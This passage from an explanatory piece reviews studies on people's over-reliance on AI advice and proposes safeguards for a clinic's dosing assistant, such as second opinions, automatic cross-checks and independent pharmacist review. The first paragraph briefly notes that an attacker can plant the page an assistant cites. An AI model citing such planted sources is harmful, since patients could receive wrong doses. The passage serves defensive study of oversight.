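*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Sources would be a weaker safeguard against an attacker, who can plant the page that the assistant cites.

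People could also be allowed to ask for a second opinion when they want one. In the third experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 336 participants, those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice and did not reject correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Participants chose whether to ask, so the result may partly reflect differences between those who asked and those who didn't. A doctor would have no reason to ask about a plausible dose such as 42 mg, so the clinic should still compare channels automatically.

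Lee and Lee suggest that the display should show whether advisers share tools, memory or sources. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining what a disagreement implies about reliability, and perhaps showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. Neither team tested its suggestion. For the clinic, a useful message might be "two of these three answers come from the same base model", which would at least discourage the doctor from counting those two as separate confirmations.

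Lu and colleagues cite studies in which training people on how a model behaves reduced inappropriate reliance, but they note that such training has worked only for some people. Morey and colleagues recommend testing staff and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting each group separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. The clinic could include past patients for whom the assistant recommends 72 mg instead of 30 mg and count how many staff sign the prescription. The clinic would have to test the people who do the job, because neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a bad recommendation.

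People also often combine advice poorly. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which a simple average or majority vote usually beat people who chose among several opinions. This is another reason to let a program compare the recorded answers and decide which cases need review. The pharmacist who gets a disputed case could work out a dose from the patient's records and a separately obtained INR before opening the three recommendations. Seeing their doses of 30, 32 and 72 mg first would save a few minutes, but the pharmacist's answer would no longer be an independent check on them.
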